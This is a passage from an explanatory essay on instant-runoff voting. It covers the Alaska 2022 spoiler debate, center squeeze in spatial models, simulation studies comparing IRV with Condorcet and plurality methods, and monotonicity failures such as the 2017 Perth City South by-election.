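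Whether Hafner's supporters would have voted differently if he had not been on the ballot is a separate question. Hutzler (2026), in *Alaska's real spoiler wasn't Dan Sullivan. And he helped the GOP*, calls Hafner a spoiler because his vote was larger than Begich's margin and 11,465 ballots were exhausted when he dropped out. (Her outlet's founder chairs the law firm that represents Peltola's campaign.) As in Florida, a vote larger than the margin is not enough to show this, because the answer depends on how the people who ranked neither Begich nor Hill would have voted without him.

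In Hanson's estimate, Hill lost by 7,998 votes, and 10,897 ballots were exhausted when Hafner was eliminated. If all those voters had chosen between Begich and Hill, Hill would have needed 86.7 percent of them to win. The ballots that did transfer from Hafner went to Hill by 10,270 to 1,570, also 86.7 percent. The official result was slightly closer, and I estimate that Hill would have needed at most about 84 percent based on that count.

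Hill may therefore have lost the seat because Hafner ran, but only if nearly all of these voters would have voted in the House race and favoured Hill as strongly as the others did. On Hanson's figures, Hill would have lost if 2,900 of them had skipped the race, even with the votes of all the rest.

Accounts differ on how many of them knew who Hafner was. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, told Hutzler that many people simply voted for the Democrat on the ballot. Bohrer reported that an undisclosed sender had texted voters in support of Hafner, and that his biography in the state's election materials did not mention prison. Hafner's mother told Bohrer it was "next to impossible" for voters not to know.

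Voters who wanted Hafner and preferred Hill to Begich had no reason to leave Hill unranked. Because of later-no-harm, ranking Hill second could not have hurt Hafner, and it would have given those voters a vote in the last round.

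## How a compromise candidate with few first choices is eliminated

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) resists minor candidates and clones because it eliminates whoever has the fewest first choices, but the same step can remove a candidate who would beat every rival head to head. This happened to Andy Montroll in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and to Nick Begich in Alaska's 2022 special election. In the 100-voter election, it happens to C, who would beat either L or R but has only 27 first choices because they hold positions close to C's on either side.

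### Three candidates on a line

In the simplest spatial model, every voter and candidate has a position on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), and voters rank candidates from nearest to farthest. Suppose voters are spread evenly along the line, with candidates L at 0.22, C at 0.50 and R at 0.76.

Voters prefer the nearer of two candidates, so the midpoint between the candidates separates their supporters. The midpoint of L and C is 0.36, so the 36 percent of voters to its left rank L first. The midpoint of C and R is 0.63, so the 37 percent to its right rank R first. The 27 percent in between rank C first. The midpoint of L and R is 0.49, so 13 percent of voters rank C first and L second, and 14 percent rank C first and R second. These are the rankings in the 100-voter election.

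If the candidates stand at l, c and r, C's share is

(c + r)/2 − (l + c)/2 = (r − l)/2.

The c cancels out, so C's share is half the distance between the two rivals, wherever C stands between them. Here the distance is 0.54, so C gets 27 percent. If C moves from 0.50 to 0.49, C still has 27 percent, while L falls to 35.5 percent and R rises to 37.5 percent.

C can still escape elimination by moving toward one rival and taking some of that rival's votes. If C stands at 0.30, C has 27 percent, L has 26 and R has 47. L is eliminated, L's ballots go to C, and C beats R by 53 to 47. C therefore wins at 0.30 but would lose at the exact center. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, find the same incentive to move away from the center in a more general model. The more polarized the voters are, the farther from the center a moderate has to stand to win.

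With voters spread evenly, two moderate rivals squeeze the center harder than two extreme ones do. If L moved in to 0.30 and R to 0.70, C's share under the formula would fall to 20 percent.

C wins head to head because C is the favourite of the median voter, the one with half the electorate on each side. Against any rival to the right, C gets the median voter and everyone to the left, which is a majority, and the reverse holds against a rival to the left. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner whenever preferences are single-peaked. This means that the candidates can be ordered from left to right so that each voter likes them less the farther they are from the voter's favourite on either side.

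L is the spoiler in this election, since C would have beaten R if L had not stood. L's 36 supporters all rank R last, so by standing, L brings about the result they like least. Every center squeeze with three candidates has a spoiler. IRV eliminates the Condorcet winner first, and if the loser of the final round had not stood, the winner would have faced the Condorcet winner and lost.

Voters seldom differ on only one dimension. McCune and Wilson show that the squeeze also occurs when voters differ on two, and that in their simulations it is usually present when IRV elects a weak candidate.

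### How few first choices a Condorcet winner can have

In a three-candidate race, a candidate with only one first choice can beat each rival head to head and still be eliminated under IRV. Suppose 50 voters rank A, M, B, another 50 rank B, M, A, and one voter ranks M first. M would beat either A or B head to head by 51 to 50. IRV eliminates M first, and the second choice of M's one voter then decides between A and B.

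A candidate M with no first choices cannot be the Condorcet winner of a three-way race, because one of the other two must have at least half of the first choices, and all those voters prefer that rival to M. M can be the Condorcet winner with four candidates, as in the earlier example where all 100 voters rank M second and M beats each of the others. IRV still eliminates M first. This cannot happen when voters and candidates lie on a line, because the median voter then ranks the Condorcet winner first.

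### France in 2007

The two-round system can eliminate compromise candidates in the same way, since whoever comes third misses the second round. In the French presidential election of 2007, the centrist François Bayrou ran against Nicolas Sarkozy of the centre-right and the Socialist Ségolène Royal. Sarkozy received 31.18 percent of the first-round vote, Royal 25.87 and Bayrou 18.57. Sarkozy then beat Royal in the second round by 53.06 percent to 46.94.

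During the campaign, pollsters also asked how people would vote in other possible second rounds. Polls from February and March generally had Bayrou beating both Sarkozy and Royal, so he was probably the Condorcet winner at that stage. These polls are weaker evidence than ranked ballots because respondents were judging a contest that never took place, and two more weeks of campaigning against a single opponent could have cost Bayrou support.

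IRV would probably have eliminated Bayrou too. The other nine candidates had 24.38 percent of the vote, and to overtake Royal he needed to gain 7.30 points more from their voters than she did. But six of the nine were smaller left-wing candidates with 10.57 percent of the vote, and most of their voters would presumably have ranked Royal above him.

### How IRV compares with first-past-the-post

A center squeeze is a failure of IRV, but compromise candidates usually do worse under FPTP. With three candidates, FPTP elects the Condorcet winner only if that candidate has the most first choices, while IRV does so unless that candidate has the fewest. If L had 30 first choices, C 33 and R 37, R would win under FPTP. Under IRV, L would be eliminated and L's ballots would go to C, who would win 63 to 37.

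Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, extended the comparison to four candidates. If preferences are single-peaked and FPTP elects the median voter's favourite, C, then IRV also elects C. C has the most first choices, so IRV does not eliminate C first, and as the median voter's favourite C would win any last round. C can therefore lose only by coming last when three candidates remain, which requires both rivals to overtake C with ballots from the first candidate eliminated. Those ballots go only to that candidate's neighbours on the line, so the eliminated candidate must have stood between the two rivals, with C at one end. But then C, as the median voter's favourite, would have had a majority of first choices and already won.

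With five candidates the guarantee fails. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023), in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, give an example with voters spread evenly from 0 to 1 and candidates at roughly 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the first candidate is at 0.01, the first-choice shares are 10.5, 24.5, 30, 25 and 10 percent, and FPTP elects the center candidate. IRV eliminates the two candidates at the ends, which raises those at 0.2 and 0.8 to 35 percent each, and then eliminates the center candidate, who still has 30 percent.

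Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that IRV shuts out candidates at the fringes. The theorem assumes that voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, that they rank all candidates by distance and that at least three candidates stand:

- If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, inclusive, then the IRV winner stands between 1/6 and 5/6.
- No narrower interval centered on 1/2 has this property.
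- If no candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the one closest to 1/2 wins.

The proof uses the formula for C's share. When only one candidate, x, remains between 1/6 and 5/6 and there are still rivals on both sides, those rivals are more than 2/3 apart, so x has more than a third of the votes. Some other candidate must then have less than a third, so x is not eliminated. Eliminations continue until no rivals remain on one side. At that point x is closer to the center than any remaining rival and has a majority.

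The interval cannot be narrower because rivals just inside its ends can cause a candidate at the center to be eliminated. With candidates at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, the first-choice shares are 33.5, 33 and 33.5 percent, so the center candidate is eliminated.

FPTP has no such protected interval. Suppose candidates at 0.10, 0.70 and 0.80 receive 40, 35 and 25 percent of first choices. FPTP elects the candidate at 0.10, although the other two stand between 1/6 and 5/6. IRV eliminates the candidate at 0.80 and elects the one at 0.70 with 60 percent. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that under FPTP, any candidate who is not at the very end of the line can win if there are enough other candidates along the rest of it. As the number of randomly placed candidates grows, the FPTP winner becomes equally likely to come from any part of the line. Under IRV, a candidate outside the interval can win only if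 nobody stands inside it, which has a 1 in 243 chance with five randomly placed candidates.

This is good evidence that IRV keeps out fringe candidates when a moderate stands. It is much weaker evidence about the center, since the protected interval contains two-thirds of the electorate. L at 0.22 and R at 0.76 are both inside it, so either could beat C without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee also depends on having a single dimension. In *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025), Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg prove that if voters spread evenly over a rectangle, or over a box with more dimensions, IRV protects no region smaller than the whole. For any smaller region, there is some set of candidates in which one stands inside the region but one from outside it wins. They also found an irregular two-dimensional arrangement of voters that does have a protected region, so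 the arrangement of voters matters too. Even without a guarantee, IRV may still tend to elect moderates in two dimensions.

### Voters who cluster at the extremes

Polarization weakens IRV's protection of moderates and can reverse it. Tomlinson and colleagues (2023) prove that a protected interval still exists under moderate polarization, but that the effect reverses once more than a third of voters lie to the left of 1/4 and, by symmetry, more than a third to the right of 3/4.

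Suppose 40 percent of voters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 on a line from 0 to 1, another 40 percent between 0.8 and 1, and the remaining 20 percent in between. If the left and right thirds of the line each have at least one candidate, no candidate in the middle third can win under IRV. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the one at 0.5 gets 10 percent of first choices and is eliminated first.

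Atkinson and Ganz (2023) show that the center candidate's share of first choices also depends on which voters become more extreme. They place one candidate at the median voter's position and draw one rival at random from the voters on each side. A voter on the right ranks the center candidate first only if the voter is less than halfway from the center to the right-wing candidate. If fairly moderate voters move outward, some of them cross that halfway point and the center candidate loses first choices. If only the most extreme voters move outward, the center candidate loses no first choices and tends to gain some, because the rivals are drawn from the same voters and so tend to stand farther apart.

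They argue that the United States is in the first situation. They cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64 percent in 1994 to 95 percent in 2017, while the share of Democrats more liberal than the median Republican rose from 70 to 97 percent. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure how little the parties overlap. The overlap can shrink when liberals leave the Republican Party and conservatives leave the Democratic Party, even if just as many voters as before hold moderate views.

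### Simulated elections in American states

*Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) estimates what IRV would do in each state. Using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, the researchers placed voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with either party. In each simulated election, they randomly chose four voters as the candidates, to match the maximum in Alaska's general elections, and every voter ranked all four from nearest to farthest.

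The simulations compared IRV with a Condorcet method, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. According to Foley's summary on Election Law Blog, the Condorcet method's winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV's in every state, and the gap was much larger in states where voters formed two opposing clusters. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that IRV helps least in polarized states, where reformers most want it to help.

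McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, repeated the exercise with less idealized voters. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, which produced three clusters in most states, and built a second version in which most of the middle cluster moved to the side of the party they leaned towards. They then changed how voters behaved in three ways:

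- **Short ballots:** With four candidates, voters ranked only those within 0.26 of their own position on a line of length 1. The cutoff makes about a third of ballots rank one candidate, as in real American elections. In a separate test, voters shortened their ballots at random.
- **Abstention:** Voters stayed at home if no candidate stood within 0.14 of them.
- **Uncertainty:** Each voter misjudged each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

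The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states, again on a line of length 1.

| Voters and candidates | Behavior | Condorcet method | IRV | FPTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, four candidates | Idealized | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.197 |
| | Short ballots by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.197 |
| | Short ballots at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.197 |
| | Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.203 |
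| | Uncertainty | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.212 |
| | All three changes | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.203 |
| Three clusters, four candidates | Idealized | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.156 |
| | All three changes | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.175 |
| Three clusters, three candidates | Idealized | 0.110 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| | All three changes | 0.146 | 0.151 | 0.170 |

FPTP elects the least moderate winners in every row. With idealized voters in two clusters, IRV's winners are about 41 percent farther from the median voter than the Condorcet method's. This agrees with Atkinson and colleagues. With all three changes, the gap shrinks to about 6 percent.

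The gap between the Condorcet method and IRV narrows mainly because the Condorcet method does worse. Its average distance rises from 0.101 to 0.173, while IRV's rises from 0.142 to 0.183. IRV's lead over FPTP also shrinks, from 0.055 to 0.020, so the changes weaken the case for IRV as well.

Ballots that leave candidates unranked cause most of the harm to a compromise candidate, who needs the second choices of voters on both sides. In the 100-voter election, suppose 27 of L's 36 supporters ranked only L. R would then beat C by 37 to 36. Because R also beats L, R would be the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast, even though 63 voters prefer C to R.

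How far these results apply to real elections is uncertain. McCune and colleagues had no data for setting the size of voters' misjudgments, and they do not know whether Americans leave candidates unranked because those candidates are too far from them. Under a Condorcet method, voters might rank more candidates because their lower choices would count from the start. But candidates would have a reason to tell supporters to rank nobody else, which they lack under IRV because ranking more candidates there cannot hurt a voter's higher choices (later-no-harm).

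IRV and the Condorcet method can also elect different candidates even when their winners are, on average, similarly close to the median voter. In Michigan, with three clusters, four candidates and all three changes, they chose different winners in about 35 percent of elections, although IRV's winners were slightly closer on average. The Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative candidates there, and IRV more often elected centrist or somewhat liberal ones.

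### Candidates who never stand

Both sets of simulations use randomly chosen candidates. In real elections, politicians decide whether to run and which positions to take, and one who expects to be squeezed out may not run.

Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, illustrate this with Ohio's US Senate race in 2022. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, retired, and JD Vance, whom Donald Trump backed, beat the Democrat Tim Ryan. Foley and Maskin guess how voters would have ranked the three if Portman had run as an independent:

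| Voters (percent) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Ryan | Portman | Vance |
| 7 | Portman | Ryan | Vance |
| 9 | Portman | Vance | Ryan |
| 46 | Vance | Portman | Ryan |

Under these guessed rankings, Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38, but with 16 percent of first choices he would have lost under FPTP, a two-round system or IRV. The rankings illustrate the incentive but don't prove that Portman would have won under a Condorcet method. If Foley and Maskin are right about the incentive, records of past IRV elections understate the problem because they leave out candidates who avoided a squeeze by not running.

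Atkinson and Ganz argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that the threat of a moderate entering the race keeps two parties at the center only if the moderate could win when they stray from it. In one of their examples, 35 percent of voters are liberals, 20 percent are left-leaning moderates, 5 percent are right-leaning moderates and 40 percent are conservatives. A candidate at the median position gets 25 percent of first choices and is eliminated under IRV, and Left then beats Right by 55 to 45. Left would have won by the same margin without the moderate, so neither party has much to fear from one entering.

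Other models of how candidates choose their positions differ on whether IRV makes those positions more moderate. Tomlinson and colleagues cite work by Dellis and others in which two-party competition can produce more extreme positions under FPTP than under IRV if voters are unevenly distributed. *Politics Transformed?* describes a model in which candidates either mobilize their core supporters or court undecided voters. In that model, IRV pushes the candidates farther apart when voters are not very engaged, when they are strongly attached to a party, or when one candidate has many more core supporters than the other.

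### Whether the candidate with the fewest first choices should win

A center squeeze is a failure only if the eliminated candidate had a claim to the seat. Foley and Maskin think the candidate did, mainly because of majority rule. If R wins the 100-voter election, 63 voters would rather have C than R.

Another argument for C is that L should not affect the choice between C and R. Suppose every voter moves L to the bottom of the ballot. C then has 63 first choices and R has 37, so any reasonable rule elects C. No voter has changed their preference between C and R, so R should not have won before the move either. L had no better claim than R, with fewer first choices and 51 voters ranking L last. C should therefore have won.

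Advocates of IRV answer that a winner needs a base of committed supporters. According to FairVote's *Defining the spoiler effect*, the spoiler effect occurs when vote-splitting produces a result that only a minority prefers, and IRV prevents this by requiring a majority of the ballots still in the count. In the 100-voter election, R beats L by 51 to 49 in the last round, but that round does not compare R with C. Only a minority prefers R to C, so FairVote's standard gives no reason to prefer R to C.

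A better objection is that rankings do not show how strongly voters feel. Sightline (2017), a think tank defending IRV against its critics, says the Condorcet winner does not necessarily have the most support. The 73 voters who rank C second may like C almost as much as their favourite or merely find C less bad than the alternative. Foley and Maskin accept that a Condorcet method ignores such differences.

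The number of first choices does not measure strength of feeling either. On the line, C's share depends only on how far apart L and R stand, so if L and R moved closer together, C would lose first choices without any voter liking C less. The model measures dislike by distance, and on average voters are closer to C (0.25) than to R (0.32) or L (0.33). The objection is stronger when a candidate is everyone's second choice because few people know much about them, which could be true of M, whom nobody ranks first.

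Even if a compromise candidate has a well-founded claim to the seat, the public may not accept it. McCune and colleagues point out that with three candidates, a Condorcet method differs from IRV only when it elects the candidate with the fewest first choices. Voters may see that as giving the seat to the person who came last. McCune and colleagues also worry that if the median position always wins, all the candidates may move there, leaving voters little to choose between and potential challengers little reason to stand.

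Foley and Maskin propose a ballot that would avoid reporting first choices. Three candidates would reach the general election, and each voter would mark a preference in each pair: L or C, C or R, L or R. Election officials would publish only the three head-to-head totals, so C's 27 first choices would not appear. Foley and Maskin leave open whether voters would accept the result.

Others would keep IRV's eliminations but change the test for who drops out. Foley (2023), in *Total Vote Runoff*, would eliminate the candidate with the fewest total votes across all rankings, which is equivalent to the lowest Borda score. In the 100-voter election, C has 127 Borda points, R has 88 and L has 85, so L drops out and C beats R by 63 to 37. The Coombs rule, which Grofman and Feld recommend to people who like IRV, eliminates the candidate with the most last places. This is also L, who has 51 last places,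 while R has 49 and C has none. Both rules count lower choices from the start, so they don't satisfy later-no-harm.

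## How gaining votes can cost a candidate an instant-runoff election

R wins the 100-voter election because C drops out first and leaves L as the only opponent. Against C, R would lose by 63 to 37. R's victory therefore depends on L staying ahead of C, and R can destroy it by taking too many votes from L. Suppose ten of L's 36 supporters move R from last place to first and still rank L above C:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
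|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | L | C | R |
| 10 | R | L | C |
| 13 | C | L | R |
| 14 | C | R | L |
| 37 | R | C | L |

R now has 47 first choices, C has 27 and L has 26. L drops out instead of C, all 26 of L's ballots go to C, and C beats R by 53 to 47. R has moved up on ten ballots and down on none, and has lost the seat. Both times, the winner is the candidate those ten voters ranked last, R before the change and C after it.

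As switchers raise R's first choices from 37, R goes from winning to losing and back to winning. With eight switchers, L still has 28 votes and R wins. Nine would leave L and C tied for last place. Ten, eleven or twelve elect C, thirteen produce a 50–50 last round, and fourteen give R 51 first choices and an immediate win.

### Upward and downward failure

Miller (2017), in *Closeness matters*, defines the two kinds of monotonicity failure by comparing a ballot profile B with a second profile, B′, cast by the same voters:

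- **Upward failure:** X wins under B and loses under B′, although B′ differs from B only in that some voters rank X higher.
- **Downward failure:** X loses under B and wins under B′, although B′ differs from B only in that some voters rank X lower.

In both cases, every voter keeps the other candidates in the same order relative to one another.

Reversing the order of the two profiles turns any upward failure into a downward failure. R loses in the table above, but wins if the ten voters who rank R, L, C move R back to the bottom. Two of them moving R would be enough, because L would then have 28 votes to C's 27, C would be eliminated, and R would beat L by 59 to 41.

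A single example of either kind shows that a voting rule is non-monotonic, but not that every election under the rule is at risk. Miller therefore calls the rule non-monotonic and a particular set of ballots "vulnerable" to failure.

### Smith's 1973 proof

IRV shares this weakness with a family of rules. In *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, Smith (1973) studied rules that award points by rank and rules that use such points to decide who drops out. Under the second kind, with three candidates, a first choice is worth one point, a second choice t points and a last choice nothing, where t is any fixed number from 0 to 1. The candidate with the lowest score drops out, and the other two meet head to head. IRV is the case t = 0.

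The web page *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* sets out Smith's proof that all these rules are non-monotonic. It needs only one election with 37 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 8 | C | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A scores 14 + 11t, B scores 12 + 13t and C scores 11 + 13t. C has the lowest score for every permitted t, so it drops out, and A then beats B by 22 to 15.

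Now suppose the three voters who rank B, A, C and the three who rank C, B, A each move A up one place, above B. A's score rises to 17 + 11t, B's falls to 9 + 13t and C's does not change. B drops out, and C beats A by 20 to 17. If the six voters make their changes one at a time, at some point moving A up on a single ballot must stop A from winning.

The proof covers both alternatives to IRV from the previous section. The Coombs rule is the case t = 1, and Foley's Total Vote Runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, is the case t = ½. But Total Vote Runoff is less prone to upward failure than IRV. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, so Total Vote Runoff never eliminates one, and a Condorcet winner who moves up on some ballots is still the Condorcet winner. It can therefore have an upward failure only in an election with no Condorcet winner,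 such as Smith's, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. IRV can fail without such a cycle, as it does in the 100-voter election.

Miller writes that Doron and Kronick pointed out in 1977 that Smith's result also applies to the single transferable vote, and that political scientists began to take notice.

### When a winner can lose by gaining votes

Miller gives the exact conditions under which a three-candidate IRV election is vulnerable, assuming that every voter ranks all three candidates and that there are enough voters for ties not to matter. X is the winner, Y is the loser of the last round and Z is the candidate who drops out first. They receive x, y and z of the n first choices.

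X already beats Y, and would beat Y more easily after moving up, so X can lose only by meeting Z in the last round instead. For that to happen, Y must be eliminated before Z, and that can happen only if X takes first choices from Y. Taking them from Z would only make Z weaker, and moving from third place to second changes nobody's first-choice total.

X must take more than y − z votes from Y to push Y below Z. But X must not reach a majority in doing so, because the count would then end with X as the winner. Both things are possible only if

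x + (y − z) < n/2.

Since x + y = n − z, the left side equals n − 2z. The inequality therefore becomes z > n/4, which does not depend on how the other votes divide between X and Y.

Z must also beat X in the new last round. This is impossible if Z would lose to X on the original ballots, because the switch only moves X up. If Z would beat X on the original ballots, Z can still do so after the switch. X can first win over the supporters of Y who rank X second. These voters already preferred X to Z, so their switch doesn't affect the contest between X and Z. If there are too few of them to bring Y down to z votes, X takes the rest from supporters of Y who rank Z second. Y's z remaining ballots then all rank Z second, so Z ends up with 2z votes, which is more than half of n.

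Upward failure is therefore possible exactly when the plurality loser has more than a quarter of the first choices and would beat the IRV winner head to head. In the 100-voter election, C has 27 first choices and beats R by 63 to 37, so both conditions hold. If C had 24 and L and R had 38 each, R would have to take 15 votes from L to push L below C, and would then have 53 and win outright.

A minor candidate like Ralph Nader in Florida has far too few votes to create this problem. It also cannot arise when the leader on first choices would beat each rival head to head, because the eliminated candidate then does not beat the winner.

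### When a loser can win by losing votes

With the same labels, Y loses to X in the last round. Y could win if some of its first-choice votes went to Z instead, so that X was eliminated in Z's place and Y then beat Z.

Suppose k of Y's supporters put Z first. Z must overtake X, so k must be more than x − z. Y must stay ahead of X, so k must be less than y − x. Some k meets both requirements only if y − x is greater than x − z. Since y + z = n − x, this means x < n/3, so the winner, X, must have less than a third of the first choices.

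If a supporter ranks Y lower and changes nothing else, that voter's second choice moves to the top, so Y also needs more than x − z supporters who rank Z second. Y must then beat Z in the new last round. Z enters it with just over x votes and receives every ballot that ranks X first and Z second, so x plus the number of those ballots must be less than n/2.

Only the plurality winner can gain in this way, because X has less than a third of the first choices and Z has fewer than X. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, a defence of IRV and the single transferable vote, derives equivalent conditions and calls the situation a leaky coalition. X and Z stand against Y, and Z's supporters mostly pass their votes to X, but more of X's supporters pass theirs to Y. Y would therefore rather have X drop out.

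Miller gives an election that is vulnerable in both directions:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Y | Z | X |
| 32 | X | Y | Z |
| 30 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose that, among 100 voters, Y has 38 first choices, X has 32 and Z has 30. Z drops out and X beats Y by 62 to 38. If nine of Y's supporters move X to the top, X has 41 first choices, Z has 30 and Y has 29. Y then drops out and Z beats X by 59 to 41, so the extra first choices make X lose. If three of Y's original supporters put Z first instead, Y has 35, Z has 33 and X has 32. X drops out and Y beats Z by 67 to 33, so Y wins because it lost votes.

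The majority preferences in this election form a cycle, as they must in any three-candidate election vulnerable to both upward and downward monotonicity failure. X beat Y in the count, upward failure requires a majority to prefer Z to X, and downward failure requires a majority to prefer Y to Z.

### Left-right contests and clones

Suppose voters and candidates line up on one left-right scale, with L, C and R in that order, and no candidate has a majority of first choices. The median voter then ranks C first, so C beats both rivals head to head.

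C therefore wins under IRV unless C has the fewest first choices. If C wins, no other candidate beats the winner head to head, so upward failure is impossible. If C comes last, C beats the winner head to head, and upward failure then depends only on whether C has more than a quarter of the first choices. Miller concludes that an election on a single scale is vulnerable to upward failure exactly when the centrist has the fewest first choices but more than a quarter of them.

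Each of these elections is a center squeeze, but a center squeeze can't produce this failure when the squeezed candidate has too few first-choice votes. If L and R moved in to 0.30 and 0.70 on the line in the previous section, for example, C would have 20 percent of first choices and would still beat either rival head to head, but neither L nor R could lose by taking votes from the other. The monotonicity failure therefore disappears as the squeeze gets tighter, which makes it a poor measure of how badly IRV treats compromise candidates.

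Downward failure cannot happen on a single scale. The winner who would drop out has to be C, because the other two roles in the failure require a candidate who loses a head-to-head contest, and C beats both rivals. The failure would then require voters who rank one extreme first, the other second and C last, and no such voters exist on a single scale. The ten voters with ballots R, L, C in the first table of this section rank the candidates this way, which is why R could win that election by losing votes.

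Upward failure can also affect clones. Suppose A and B are clones with 32 and 28 first choices, and D has 40. All of D's supporters rank B second and A last. Under FPTP, D would win although 60 voters rank D last. Under IRV, B drops out and A beats D by 60 to 40. But if 13 of D's supporters move A to the top, A has 45 first choices, B has 28 and D has 27. D drops out and B beats A by 55 to 45. D still loses, but A has lost the seat to B by gaining first choices from D's voters.

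### Perth City South, 2017

In November 2017, voters in the Perth City South ward in Scotland filled one vacant council seat. Scottish councils use the single transferable vote, which is the same as IRV when there is only one seat to fill. Who Can I Vote For?'s *Perth and Kinross local by-election* lists the first-choice votes for the six candidates. Pauline Leitch of the Scottish National Party had 1,780, the Conservative Audrey Coates 1,734, the Liberal Democrat Liz Barrett 1,597, and the other three 441 between them.

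McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, obtained the full rankings. After the three minor candidates had dropped out, the ballots stood as follows:

| First choice of the three | Ranked neither rival | Barrett next | Coates next | Leitch next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett | 770 | – | 619 | 344 | 1,733 |
| Coates | 846 | 867 | – | 49 | 1,762 |
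| Leitch | 1,167 | 620 | 96 | – | 1,883 |

Barrett started 137 votes behind Coates. Transfers narrowed the gap to 29, according to Ballot Box Scotland's *Back Catalogue Bonus Perth City South 23rd of November 2017*. She was then eliminated, and Coates beat Leitch by 2,381 votes to 2,227.

Barrett would have beaten Coates head to head by 2,353 to 1,858 and Leitch by 2,600 to 1,932. This was a center squeeze, and Barrett had 32 percent of the remaining ballots, well above a quarter.

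Suppose that 151 of the voters who ranked only Leitch had instead ranked Coates first and Leitch second. Coates would have had 1,913 votes, Barrett 1,733 and Leitch 1,732. Leitch would have dropped out by one vote, sending 620 ballots to Barrett and 96 to Coates. Barrett would then have won by 2,353 to 2,009, so Coates would have lost the seat by gaining 151 supporters. Any number of such switchers from 151 to 494 would have given the same result, and 495 would have produced a tie between Barrett and Coates.

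Miller's conditions don't strictly apply here, because about half of these ballots rank only one of the three candidates. McCune and Graham-Squire instead used programs that changed ballots and reran the count, then checked by hand each failure the programs found.

Leitch could not have used downward failure to win. Her supporters could easily have lifted Barrett above Coates, but Barrett would then have beaten Leitch.

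It is unlikely that 151 people would make this change. Of Leitch's 1,883 ballots, only 96 ranked Coates next, while 620 ranked Barrett. Scottish National Party supporters who were open to another party mostly preferred the Liberal Democrats to the Conservatives.

### Whether voters could exploit it

Theorists call the deliberate use of downward failure the pushover tactic. Supporters of one candidate rank a weak rival first, hoping this rival will eliminate a stronger one and then lose the last round. In the first table of this section, R's supporters could try this with L as the pushover. The tactic would work only if between two and ten of them put L first. If only one did, L and C would tie for last place, and if twelve did, L would win the last round by 51 to 49.

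FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* argues that nobody is likely to try to help their favourite by ranking a weak opponent first, because voters would need reliable information about other people's rankings and could make their favourite lose if too many of them took part. The tactic is easier under the two-round system, where voters who helped the weak opponent in the first round can return to their favourite in the second. Under IRV, a ballot that ranks the weak opponent first still counts for that opponent in the last round.

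The tactic is riskier for some of R's supporters than for others. Sincere voting elects C, the last choice of the ten voters who rank R, L, C, so if they have read the race correctly, the tactic cannot leave them worse off. They would regret it only if they were wrong and R would have won anyway. The 37 voters who rank R, C, L take a bigger risk, because the pushover, L, is their last choice and could win. Both groups need a very precise forecast, because L and C are one vote apart in an electorate of 100, a gap much smaller than the usual error in an opinion poll.

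Upward failure also makes a stranger kind of tactical voting possible. In Miller's 38/32/30 election, nine of Y's supporters could elect Z, their second choice, instead of X, their last choice, by ranking X first.

Eggers and Nowacki estimated how much voters could gain from any kind of tactical voting, including the simpler tactic of ranking a compromise candidate first. Their calculations, described in the Journal of Politics blog post *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted tactically, the average benefit from tactical voting was about five times as large under FPTP as under IRV. The difference was even larger when predictions were less precise.

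One of their results partly supports the critics. When predictions were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, more voters on average had some reason to vote tactically under IRV than under FPTP, although each stood to gain less. These incentives tended to disappear as predictions became less certain or other voters became more tactical. Since real voters are seldom so well informed, the risk that they will deliberately exploit monotonicity failure is the weakest reason to worry about it.

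### Campaigns that backfire

Fox and Bruyns (2025) accept in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* that strategic voting is an unlikely cause, and argue that ordinary campaigning is a more likely one. Endorsements, debates, advertisements and scandals move voters between candidates, and those voters don't need to know how the count works.

Suppose that a week before the 100-voter election, opinion stood as in the first table of this section, with 47 voters ranking R first and C about to win. A scandal then led ten of R's supporters to move R from first place to last. R would win because of the scandal. The ballots would be the same if those ten voters had ranked R last all along, so nobody could tell from them that losing support had elected R.

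For the same reason, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the failure has no effect. Miller cites Northern Ireland's chief electoral officer, who wrote in 1995 that 22 years of elections by the single transferable vote had produced no sign of the problem. But an official sees only one set of ballots, and detecting a monotonicity failure requires comparing two.

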